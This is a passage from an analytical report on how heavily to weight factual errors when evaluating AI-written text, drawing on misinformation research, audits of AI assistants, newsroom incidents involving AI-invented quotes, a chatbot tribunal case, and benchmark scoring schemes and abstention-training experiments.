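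People planted this falsehood on purpose, so the case shows that the loop can happen but not how often it happens with an AI system's own errors. Broader evidence covers machine-written text in general rather than errors. In 2024, Creston Brooks and colleagues ran AI detectors on new English Wikipedia articles. The detectors, calibrated to wrongly flag about 1% of older articles, flagged more than 5% of the new ones as machine-written. Also in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of earlier ones. The models gradually lost the rarer information in the original data and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that keeping the original human data in the training mix largely prevents this. None of these studies tracked a particular false claim from one model to the next.

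True claims recirculate too, so the loop raises the error harm ratio only if false claims are copied more than true ones. Suppose each published claim, and each copy of it, leads to r further copies on average. If r is below 1, the claim ends up in an average of 1/(1 − r) places. With r at 0.5 for true claims and 0.6 for false ones, a true claim appears in 2 places and a false one in 2.5, so a ratio of 3 rises to 3.75. If r is instead 0.8 for false claims, the ratio rises to 7.5. There don't seem to be any good estimates of r for AI errors, and corrections would lower it.

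### How much misinformation people see

Many researchers think the public overestimates how much misinformation harms society. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of social media and found that most people see very little false or extreme content. Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of the media Americans consumed, including television. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

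On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites around the same election. The average user in that group saw about 400 times as many of these links as the average user outside it.

Budak and colleagues also warn against using shares to estimate exposure. People read many things that they never share, so retweets are weaker evidence of how many people read a story. Fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on Facebook links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

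Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue similarly in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Far more of it is already online than anyone reads, and its readers tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, so making it cheaper to produce would change little. Improving its quality would also have little effect if most people never see it, and AI can improve reliable news too. By one estimate they cite, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

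The effects on behaviour also seem smaller than headlines suggest. In a 2020 American survey, 4% of people said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19. Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the survey and traced such answers to careless or joking respondents, some of whom also claimed to have recently had a fatal heart attack. Political persuasion is difficult even with a large budget. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that showing voters an average of 754 adverts over eight months had very small effects on turnout. The 2024 elections passed without the large effects many people had predicted from AI-made propaganda.

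The debate continues, and Scientific American notes that another commentary in *Nature* called misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Both sceptical reviews rely mainly on evidence from rich democracies and acknowledge that the harm may be greater elsewhere. Even where average exposure is low, the few people who see a lot of misinformation can still be seriously harmed, which is why Budak and colleagues want platforms to concentrate on the heaviest consumers.

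### When the error comes from a trusted assistant

The sceptics mostly discuss falsehoods that someone publishes and other people choose to read. Simon and colleagues list an AI system's accidental errors as a separate worry and set it aside, partly because the systems were changing fast. They expected the errors to mislead some people with little online experience, but saw no clear way for the errors to spread and endanger society. They were writing in 2023, before Google began putting AI answers above ordinary search results for the general public.

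Their argument about demand doesn't apply to someone who asks an assistant when the polls close, because that person wants the truth. A wrong answer also wouldn't show up in most exposure figures, because researchers usually compile them by counting visits to a list of untrustworthy websites, and an assistant would not be on the list. In the EBU audit, 20% of news answers had a significant accuracy problem. At that rate, someone who asked ten such questions a week would get about two faulty answers, even if they never visited a fake news site. At an error rate of 5%, they would still get about one every two weeks.

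People are also harder to persuade when they already have firm views. Most people have no firm view on the deadline for a postal vote, and participants in the experiments with film details mostly believed the assistant. A wrong deadline can also affect behaviour directly, whereas a political advert has to change a settled attitude first.

The sceptics' case is stronger for effects on society as a whole. A private answer has one reader, and unrelated errors don't all favour the same outcome. If an assistant misinforms 1,000 random voters about where to vote, every party loses some votes and the result probably stays the same. Those voters are still harmed, but the total harm is only the sum of the harm to each of them.

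There is little reason to add a penalty for damage to society on top of the harm to individual users, except when many people receive the same error at once or when errors fall mainly on one group. Several chatbots named the same dead Pope as the current one, and a similar shared error about a voting rule could affect an election. In the ISD's audit, answers to ordinary voting questions were less reliable in Spanish than in English, so Spanish speakers would bear more of the harm.

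### Misleading stories without false statements

A story can leave readers with a false belief even if every statement in it is true. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, estimated how much such stories discouraged COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how vaccine stories changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

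Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. The flagged stories were more persuasive, but far fewer people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). If a flagged story were four times as persuasive per view, for example, the unflagged stories would need 184 times as many views in total to produce that ratio.

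One of the most widely seen stories, from the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that a doctor had died two weeks after getting the vaccine. This was true, but it suggested that the vaccine had killed him. Some people will die soon after vaccination by coincidence. If 10 million people get a vaccine, and one in 10,000 people of their age dies in an ordinary month, about 1,000 of them will die within a month of the injection even if it is perfectly safe. Someone checking the story claim by claim could find every claim true without noticing that this context was missing.

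A story's truth can still affect how much harm it does, despite the ratio of 46. The flagged stories were more harmful per view, and harm per reader matters more than a category's total to someone deciding whether to publish a particular text. Some unflagged stories may also have contained errors, since fact-checkers examine only a fraction of what people post. Facebook took steps to limit the spread of flagged stories, which probably helped to keep their total effect small. The estimates also concern people's intentions, and the researchers had to make further assumptions to estimate behaviour. Their exploratory calculation was that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the vaccine-sceptical content.

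The experiments suggest that checkers should look beyond literal statements. In VaccineNation, the best predictor of a story's effect on intentions was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk. An evaluator could ask what a typical reader would believe after reading a text, and score those beliefs for truth along with the explicit claims. This would catch the story about the doctor, though evaluators would disagree more often about what a text implies than about what it states.

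### Faults that a factuality score misses

AI assistants can mislead in similar ways. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups in which ten public health professionals and ten members of the public discussed answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews about vaccines, opioid addiction and partner violence. From these discussions, they identified nine types of low-quality information. The last column below is a judgement about what an ordinary claim-by-claim check would find.

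| Type | Example or explanation | Would a factuality check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A false or partly false statement | Yes |
| Outdated or unrepresentative conclusions | Old data presented as current | Usually |
| Contradictory or confusing statements | Two answers that conflict | If one is plainly false |
| Exaggeration | Overstating the benefits of opioids | Sometimes |
| Biased statements | Blaming a victim | Sometimes |
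| Oversimplified answers | Advice that ignores a patient's medical history | Rarely |
| Omission of critical details | No mention of a safety plan in a case of violence | No |
| Wrong order of priority | A numbered list with the most urgent step near the end | No |
| Dangerous advice | Telling someone to set boundaries with an abusive partner | Rarely |

The advice to "set clear boundaries" sounds sensible and would suit many relationships, but one professional warned that announcing new boundaries to an abuser could set off further violence. A program that extracts factual claims might also skip this advice because it is an instruction rather than a statement.

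The focus groups can't show how common these faults are, because they had only 20 participants, who were asked, in part, to imagine what could go wrong. But if such faults are common, a high factuality score could give false reassurance about health answers.

This is a good objection to judging a text by factuality alone, but it doesn't support the case for fluency or novelty. Better or more original writing won't make an answer that leaves out a safety plan any safer. Evaluators also need to check for missing context and dangerous advice, and to give these checks heavy weight too.

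The checks can also conflict. Developers who penalise false claims heavily may train a system to leave out anything it is unsure of, including warnings. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that two medicines interact dangerously. If it followed the break-even rule with an error cost ratio of 3, it would say nothing. But a false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, while a missed interaction could kill the user, so the ratio for this claim is far below 1. The assistant should mention the possible interaction and say that it isn't certain.

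## Surveys and case reports: what errors cost in trust, money and reputation

An error can harm people who never believed it, such as its publisher or someone whose name appears beside it. Surveys record how people expect to react to errors, and case reports describe what happened after some errors were discovered.

### How people say they would react

For *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the BBC and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and held workshops with 36. They used news summaries from leading AI assistants, and each summary contained one of four types of error.

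| Type of error | Share who said it would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary |
|---|---|
| Factual error, such as a wrong date | 84% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 81% |
| Wrong source, such as a link to an article without the relevant information | 76% |
| Opinion added by the assistant | 73% |

Participants consistently ranked factual errors as the most damaging, but by a narrow margin. Weights taken directly from these percentages would make a factual error count only 1.15 times as much as an added opinion. The percentages are a poor guide to weights, though, because they show how many people would lose trust, not how much each would lose. A person who would never use the assistant again counts the same as one who would keep using it more warily. The survey therefore supports a somewhat higher weight for factual errors than for the other three, but not a very high one.

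The study also can't show how factuality compares with fluency or novelty, because none of the four errors concerns either one. Wrong sources and added opinions are mostly failures of faithfulness. The comparison would have required a summary with bad grammar and another that told people only what they already knew.

The survey included a small experiment. Half the participants saw only a summary, while the other half also read a note explaining that journalists had found errors of a certain type in it. Learning about the errors raised the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" by 11 percentage points. (Ipsos timed the answers and treated quick ones as instinctive.)

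The 11-point rise is much smaller than one might expect from the 84%. The two figures measure different things, since people who already distrusted AI summaries could not add to the rise, and others may have lost some trust without disagreeing. The notes also mentioned errors "such as numbers, dates or other information" without identifying the mistake, so participants couldn't judge how serious it was. Still, the difference is a reason not to use the 84% to predict what people will do.

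### Blame for the news source

The BBC had a particular interest in whom people blame, because AI assistants often cite it. In the survey, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When asked who was at fault for an error, only 13% put a high level of blame on news providers, compared with 20% for the AI technology and 18% for the company behind it. The second result is probably the better guide, because people can easily agree with a single statement about responsibility without considering who else might be to blame. In both results, though, some people blame news outlets for mistakes the outlets didn't make.

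In the workshops, people tended to blame the AI tool for technical slips such as a wrong date, but they blamed the named source more when a mistake changed the meaning of a story, for example by misreporting key figures. If this pattern holds generally, the most serious errors also do the most damage to the outlets that assistants cite.

Citing those outlets also makes an answer more believable. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes another Ipsos survey, of 1,000 people in the UK, for the publishers' association AOP. Over 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with about 25% of those who neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it. Citing a respected newspaper can therefore make a false claim more convincing and leave the newspaper with part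 of the blame. Both surveys come from organisations that want AI companies to treat publishers better, so they had a reason to look for this kind of result.

In December 2024, a notification on some iPhones appeared to show BBC News reporting that Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial for the murder of an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not shot himself. Apple's software had introduced the error when it condensed several BBC alerts into one, but the notification appeared under the BBC's name.

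The BBC complained to Apple. More false summaries followed, including one in January that announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final had begun. Apple first promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for news apps in mid-January, about a month after the complaint. The suspension stopped new errors but didn't correct the beliefs of people who had glanced at an old alert and trusted it. Apple lost the use of a feature it had advertised heavily. The BBC's loss is harder to estimate because nobody seems to have compared trust in the BBC between people who saw the alerts and people who didn't.

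### People keep using the assistants

People don't always expect to be as careful as they say they should be. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% that they would question the information in an AI summary. One workshop participant said that most people "skim and don't notice small errors". Others said they would be more careful after finding a mistake, but some went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar names.

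Use of the assistants has also kept growing. The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys news audiences around the world every year. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital News Report 2026*, reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 1% called them their main source of news. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted the news they got from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who trust them may be more likely to start using them.

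The same chapter reports that 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 countries and territories, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. Among those users, about 44% say they always or often click through. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

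That is much less alarming than 4%, but it relies on people describing their own habits accurately. In a companion article about the AOP survey, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Reeves reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. According to Reuters Institute charts cited in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of those who click through from chatbots do so to verify facts, and 43% to find out about the source.

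The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, covers AI use more broadly. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine rich or middle-income countries in August and September 2026. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use of AI for news in the six countries with earlier data rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Of those who used AI for news, 72% trusted its answers, compared with 44% in the *Digital News Report*. The difference is at least partly because the surveys covered different countries and groups of users.

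Simon and his colleagues also asked why people use AI.

| Reason for using AI | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Faster and easier answers | 64% |
| Being able to interact in ordinary language | 56% |
| More reliable information than other sources | 21% |

These results are the best survey evidence against weighting factuality heavily. People say errors would badly damage their trust, but convenience seems to attract them to AI far more than reliability does. An evaluator who wanted to reflect users' choices might conclude that ease matters about three times as much as accuracy.

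That conclusion would be a mistake, because people's reasons for choosing something don't show how much they value each of its qualities. Airline passengers care about safety, but they often choose by price because they assume that every airline is safe enough. AI users may make a similar assumption about accuracy. In the nine-country survey, 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, and one of the BBC's workshop participants expected AI to "give out the right answer no matter what". If people assume that all AI tools are highly accurate, their choices show little about how they would react to a real difference in accuracy.

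For the same reason, growing use doesn't show that errors are harmless. In the experiments with readers, people who never learned the correct answers followed an inaccurate assistant almost as readily as an accurate one. Many of the new users have probably received wrong answers without finding out. Others must have noticed errors and carried on because the assistant was still useful, and neither survey separates the two groups.

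### Invented books and invented quotes

Reactions to particular errors are easier to trace. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books in its Sunday edition. Ten of them did not exist, although their supposed authors were real. Readers exposed the mistake on social media about two days later.

*AI in journalism*, the trade magazine Press Gazette's running record of such incidents, reports that a freelance journalist used an AI agent to create the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers (Tobitt, 2026). The *Sun-Times* inserted it without its editors reviewing it, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed it too. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its digital edition and began to require outside material to meet its own editorial standards. King Features ended its relationship with the freelancer.

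Only a third of the titles were real, which is below the break-even point whenever the error cost ratio is above 0.5. But a reader who believed the list would usually have lost at most a few minutes looking for a book. The newspapers and the freelancer lost much more, largely because the mistake was easy to check and to laugh at.

A more serious error attracted less punishment. In April 2026, *The New York Times* published a quotation in which Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, called politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and demanded that they resign their seats that night. Poilievre had not said this. The reporter had used an AI tool that summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech that the *Times* later quoted instead, Poilievre used milder language and proposed only that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians.

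The quotation stayed in the article for more than two weeks before the *Times* replaced it on 1 May and added an editors' note. In the note, the editors say that the reporter should have checked what the tool produced, but not who spotted the error. Tobitt mentions no further penalty. A reader could have formed a false impression of a national leader from the quotation, and would have had little reason to return to a two-week-old article and see the correction.

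The consequences were more serious for Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland. Menno van den Bos, a journalist at the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, found quotes he could not verify in 15 of the 53 posts on Vandermeersch's blog about journalism. Vandermeersch admitted relying on summaries by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google Gemini, and attributing to people words they had not said. Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship in journalism and society in March 2026.

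Vandermeersch had noticed invented quotes in two of his articles late in 2025 but had not corrected them, so at least some of the errors stood for months after he knew about them. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted objects that there is "little accountability in blaming a chatbot" and describes fake quotes and citations from journalists and academics as a growing problem. Invented quotes also harm the people misquoted, and the error cost ratio leaves out that harm if it counts only the harm to readers.

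Like journalism's codes of ethics, these penalties show how seriously the profession takes invented quotes, but they don't measure how much harm each error did. Employers may punish a journalist for breaking a rule or embarrassing the company, even if few readers believed the error.

### A wrong answer before a tribunal

The financial cost of an error is easier to measure when a court has to decide who owes the money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but Air Canada did not give the discount after the trip.

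Moffatt discovered the error when the airline refused the refund. In February 2023, an employee saw a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and admitted that its words were misleading, but the airline still did not pay. A year later, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have checked it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. According to The Decoder, Google has similarly argued in a dispute over false AI Overviews that people can check the sources themselves. But many don't, and a company that offers a quick answer can hardly expect every user to confirm it.

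The chatbot dates from before most companies used language models for customer service, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. The ruling does not bind other courts. But the amount helps show why a company may put too little weight on errors.

Suppose each correct answer saves the airline C$6.50 in staff time, and each wrong answer of this kind costs the customer C$650. If the airline always had to compensate the customer, one error would cancel the savings from 100 correct answers, and the chatbot would have to be 99% accurate to break even. But most people won't go to a tribunal over C$650. If only one wrong answer in 50 leads to compensation, the average error costs the airline C$13, its error cost ratio falls to 2, and the chatbot breaks even at about 67% accuracy. Each error still costs C$650, but customers bear nearly all of it. If the airline set its factuality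 threshold by its own profits, the threshold would be far too low for its customers.

An American case had the opposite outcome. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Riehl quickly found that the claim was false and never published it, and because Walters could show no loss.

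An accusation of embezzlement is far more serious than a mistake about fares, but this one did less harm because its only reader didn't believe it. Riehl could compare the answer with the lawsuit itself, though, and few readers can check so easily.

### Most errors never become cases

All these incidents became public because someone noticed the error and complained, published or sued. They can't show how often errors cause harm, and they probably give a distorted picture of which errors do.

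Public complaints can miss most of the faulty articles a site publishes, as an early case at the technology site CNET shows. In November 2022, CNET began publishing short explanations of financial topics that AI had drafted and staff had edited. After critics pointed out factual errors in one article, CNET checked all 77 and corrected 41. Some corrections were minor, such as completing a company's name, but the editor described a small number as substantial.

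The errors people notice tend to be ones that somebody is well placed to recognise. In January 2025, the Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* corrected an article about the best Dutch books of the previous year because Thomas Heerma van Voss, one of the writers it covered, saw that it described his plot wrongly. This may be partly why invented quotes are common among the newsroom cases, since the supposed speaker knows what they said. There is no such person to correct a wrong deadline for a postal vote. A voter who misses the deadline may blame their own memory, and is unlikely to contact a journalist.

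Case reports can also lead readers to overestimate the harm. Newspapers report the most embarrassing failures, so a reader who knows only these cases may think that a typical error gets somebody fired. Most of the errors in the audits were probably forgotten within minutes. The cases show that a single error can do serious harm, but to estimate the average harm, researchers would have to follow a random sample of users who received wrong answers, including those who never found out. No such study seems to exist.

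### Has bad or unoriginal writing cost as much?

Tobitt's record of more than 30 incidents gives the argument for factuality only mixed support, because false statements were not the only cause of trouble. The largest group, more than a dozen, concerns invented authors or experts. Some of their articles also contained false claims, but the main complaint was that publications had misled readers about who was writing or speaking. Several other incidents involved no reported false statement. The table compares some of these with two cases of invented quotes. All are from 2026.

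| Publication | What was wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Ars Technica* | Invented quotes from a real engineer | The site fired the reporter and apologised |
| *Berlingske* | Invented quotes and sources | The paper suspended the journalist and removed seven paragraphs |
| *The New York Times*, book review | Wording close to a review in *The Guardian* | The paper stopped working with the freelancer |
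| *Crikey* | A contributor used ChatGPT for proofreading and phrasing | The site removed four articles |
| *The Sydney Morning Herald* | An academic used AI to write an opinion article | The paper removed it |
| *Marie Claire Australia* | An AI tool's comment on its own wording was left in the text | The magazine removed the article |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | A columnist used AI without disclosing it | The opinion editor defended the column |

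The book review is the clearest counterexample, because its fault was unoriginal wording. Alex Preston, the reviewer, had used an AI tool on his draft, and he failed to remove passages it added from the *Guardian* review. A reader noticed the resemblance. Nobody reported any false statements in the review, but Preston lost his work for the *Times*, a penalty close to the one at *Ars Technica*. However, the *Times* was punishing plagiarism rather than unoriginal wording in general, and a review full of stock phrases would probably have caused no trouble.

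In most of the other cases, the fault was the use of AI itself. *Crikey* and *The Sydney Morning Herald* both had rules against it. The *Herald* cited features of the academic's style, such as needless jargon and a fondness for groups of three, as signs that AI had written the article, but said it removed the piece because contributors may not use AI to write stories. Readers seem to share some of this discomfort. In the nine-country survey, Simon and colleagues found that 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 67% for news made by humans.

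The article in *Marie Claire Australia* comes closest to a pure fault of style. The middle of the piece, which was about a film, included a comment from the AI tool that its new version felt "a little tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher said that the reporter had broken no rules, and the damage seems to have been limited to one article and some mockery. *The Telegraph* and the local news site Bristol Live made similar mistakes and deleted the stray paragraphs.

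None of the incidents in Tobitt's record arose because a text was merely dull, ungrammatical or out of date. This is weak evidence that such faults do little harm, because the record lists scandals, and dull writing doesn't cause scandals. Editors can also see clumsy prose and fix it before anyone else reads it. In 2026, the magazine *Science* unwittingly accepted an article from someone impersonating the journalist Caroline Williams. The real Williams later saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but the editors had made it publishable with some hours of work over several rounds. They discovered the false identity three months after publication. The deception did them more harm than the bad writing, because they lost the article, had to publish an embarrassing note and are trying to recover a £1,000 fee.

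Most of the harm that poor writing does after publication goes unnoticed, since readers who give up on a tedious article rarely complain, but there are signs that it could be large. In the *Digital News Report*, 36% of people who use chatbots for news said they used them to summarise complicated stories, and 30% used them to make news easier to understand. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news sites less. Publishers whose articles are hard to follow may therefore be losing readers to machines that write more clearly, and over several years that could hurt them more than an occasional scandal. Those readers benefit only if the clearer version is also accurate.

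## Scoring schemes and model experiments: how factuality is weighted and what that costs

Anyone who ranks AI systems by the quality of their text has to decide how many points to deduct for a factual error. Researchers have set this penalty in several ways, and experiments on language models show what a system loses when the penalty is large.

### Pricing errors by how bad they are

Translation researchers have long had to weigh accuracy against fluency. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in news articles translated by leading systems. The translators assigned each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and a separate severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, and a minor one is a smaller imperfection.

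| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark error by error | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of personal taste | 0 |

An error's category doesn't affect the penalty, except for the garbled passages and minor punctuation. Leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" is a fluency error, but it changes the meaning, so the penalty is 5 points, the same as for a mistranslated number.

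This is a rival to giving factuality a higher weight than fluency. An evaluator who adopts it asks only how bad a fault is, and charges the same for a trivial slip of fact as for a slightly awkward phrase. In practice, accuracy still matters more. Accuracy errors accounted for between 69% and 76% of each machine system's penalty points, because they were more frequent or more severe than fluency errors. (Accuracy in translation means faithfulness to the original.)

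However, Freitag and colleagues set the penalties without measuring harm. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking of systems stable with telling the systems apart. They also left out a "critical" level, which some versions of the scheme include, because judging it depends too much on context. For news, that is the most important level. Without it, an evaluator using their scale on the Elmsworth story would probably give the same 5 points to getting the length of the detour wrong as to sending lorries over the cracked bridge.

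### Charging for wrong answers

On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, a model earns one point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. Because the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the penalty formula that Kalai and colleagues proposed implies that a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

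Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

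These rates don't show how often a user would get a wrong answer, because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, and another answers 45 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2.

| Error cost ratio | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, rarely guesses |
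|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 36 | 43 |
| 3 | −12 | 39 |

The more cautious model does better at any ratio above about 0.7. The differences between real models are therefore large enough that a buyer could choose a different model depending on how much harm an error does. A ratio of 1 also penalizes errors only mildly. A model could do well on the test by answering whenever it is 60% sure, which would be too reckless for a newspaper.

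### Weights from doctors and from an AI model

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses weights chosen by doctors, who have some knowledge of harm. The 262 doctors wrote marking criteria for 5,000 conversations about health and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. An AI model checks which criteria an answer meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the highest possible total. An answer can therefore lose far more points for a wrong dose in one conversation than for a wrong date in another, a difference that a single weight for factuality wouldn't allow.

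Roughly a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy, slightly more concern completeness, and only about 8% concern how well the answer communicates. The doctors evidently considered omissions about as serious as false statements, as did the focus groups on public health. But HealthBench adds the points together, so an answer that loses 8 points for dangerous advice can regain them by being thorough about everything else.

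*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to set the weights. The test has 1,302 writing tasks in Chinese, in genres that range from fiction and poetry to reports and contracts. For each task, the model weights traits such as coherence, logic and richness, and other models mark the text on each trait. A contract and a short story can therefore have different weights, which suits an argument about factuality that applies only to news and information. How much an error lowers the score then depends on the first model's assessment of what the task requires.

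The resulting ranking of ten language models closely matched a ranking by people (correlation up to 0.93). This is good evidence that the scheme captures what people like, but weaker evidence that it weights errors correctly, because readers often overlook errors.

| Scheme | Price of an error | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation scheme of Freitag and colleagues | 5 if major, usually 1 if minor | Researchers, to get stable rankings |
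| AA-Omniscience | As much as a correct answer earns | The firm that runs the test |
| HealthBench | Up to 10 points, depending on the conversation | Doctors |
| Writing test of Feng and colleagues | Varies with the task | An AI model |

None of these weights is based on tracking what happened to readers. The doctors' weights probably reflect real harm most closely, but they are still professional judgements.

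### How much information a model gives up

A model can become more accurate by learning more or by producing fewer claims. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to let users choose the balance between accuracy and detail. They asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, to write biographies in which at least 80%, 90% or 100% of the facts were correct. They then trained it on biographies from which they had removed the facts to which it assigned the lowest confidence, until the remainder met the target. The table shows how often the biographies of 183 other people met each target, according to an automatic check against Wikipedia.

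| Target | No request for accuracy | Request only | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Before training, asking the model for accuracy achieved nothing. After training, the model wrote some biographies without any errors, but it still missed each target more than three quarters of the time. A biography that is 100% correct also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

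The trained model gave less detail because it had learned to drop uncertain facts. It did include slightly more facts than the untrained model at a given level of accuracy. But Gong and colleagues counted both true and false facts, so their measure doesn't show exactly how much useful information a reader would lose.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, measured the loss in true claims. They trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable steps. To produce the training examples, they checked each step against web search results and had GPT-5 rewrite the original answer, removing or softening claims from unreliable steps.

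They tested the models on five sets of questions that need long answers. "Helpfulness" here is the number of correct claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 100%. These are the averages for one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Factual precision | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 79.4% | 65.6 |
| Abstaining from whole questions | 32.5% | 32.1% | 30.2 |
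| Trained to leave out unreliable content | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.1 |
| The same, with further training from a larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% | 70.6 |

Declining whole questions worked very badly for long answers, which usually contain something worth keeping. A refusal apparently counts as zero on both precision and helpfulness, which would explain why precision fell too. Leaving out individual claims worked much better, raising precision by about 11 percentage points and lowering helpfulness by about 6.

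For a question that calls for 20 correct claims, these averages imply that the original model gives about 15.9 true claims and 10.5 false ones, while the trained model gives 14.6 true and 6.0 false. The reader loses 1.3 true claims and avoids 4.5 false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 0.3 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

The real loss of true claims may be larger, because the final answers were 63% shorter and the helpfulness score has a maximum, so it doesn't count true claims beyond the expected number. If the number of claims also fell by 63%, then for every 100 claims in the original answers, readers would lose about 34 true ones and avoid 29 false ones. The training would then be worthwhile only if a false claim did more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a true claim did good. At a ratio of 3, even this pessimistic estimate favours the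 shorter answers.

### A lenient score in disguise

The combined score in these experiments is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and helpfulness (R):

2PR / (P + R)

It looks strict, because a low value on either measure pulls it down. But suppose an answer makes A claims, of which S are true, and the expected number of true claims is K. While S is below K, the score simplifies to

2S / (A + K)

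Adding a claim raises an answer's score, on average, whenever the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. If an answer scores 0.66, a claim that is 34% likely to be true is worth including. At that score, the scoring treats a false claim as about half as harmful as a true one is useful.

The leniency may have affected how Luo and colleagues tuned their method. They treated a step as reliable if the share of its claims supported by the search results was above a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5, which correspond to ratios between 0.67 and 1, gave the best combined scores. An editor with a ratio of 3 would want a threshold of 0.75, higher than any they tried. They could easily adapt the method to a stricter user, since they derive the break-even formula in their appendix.

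### Whether the prose gets worse

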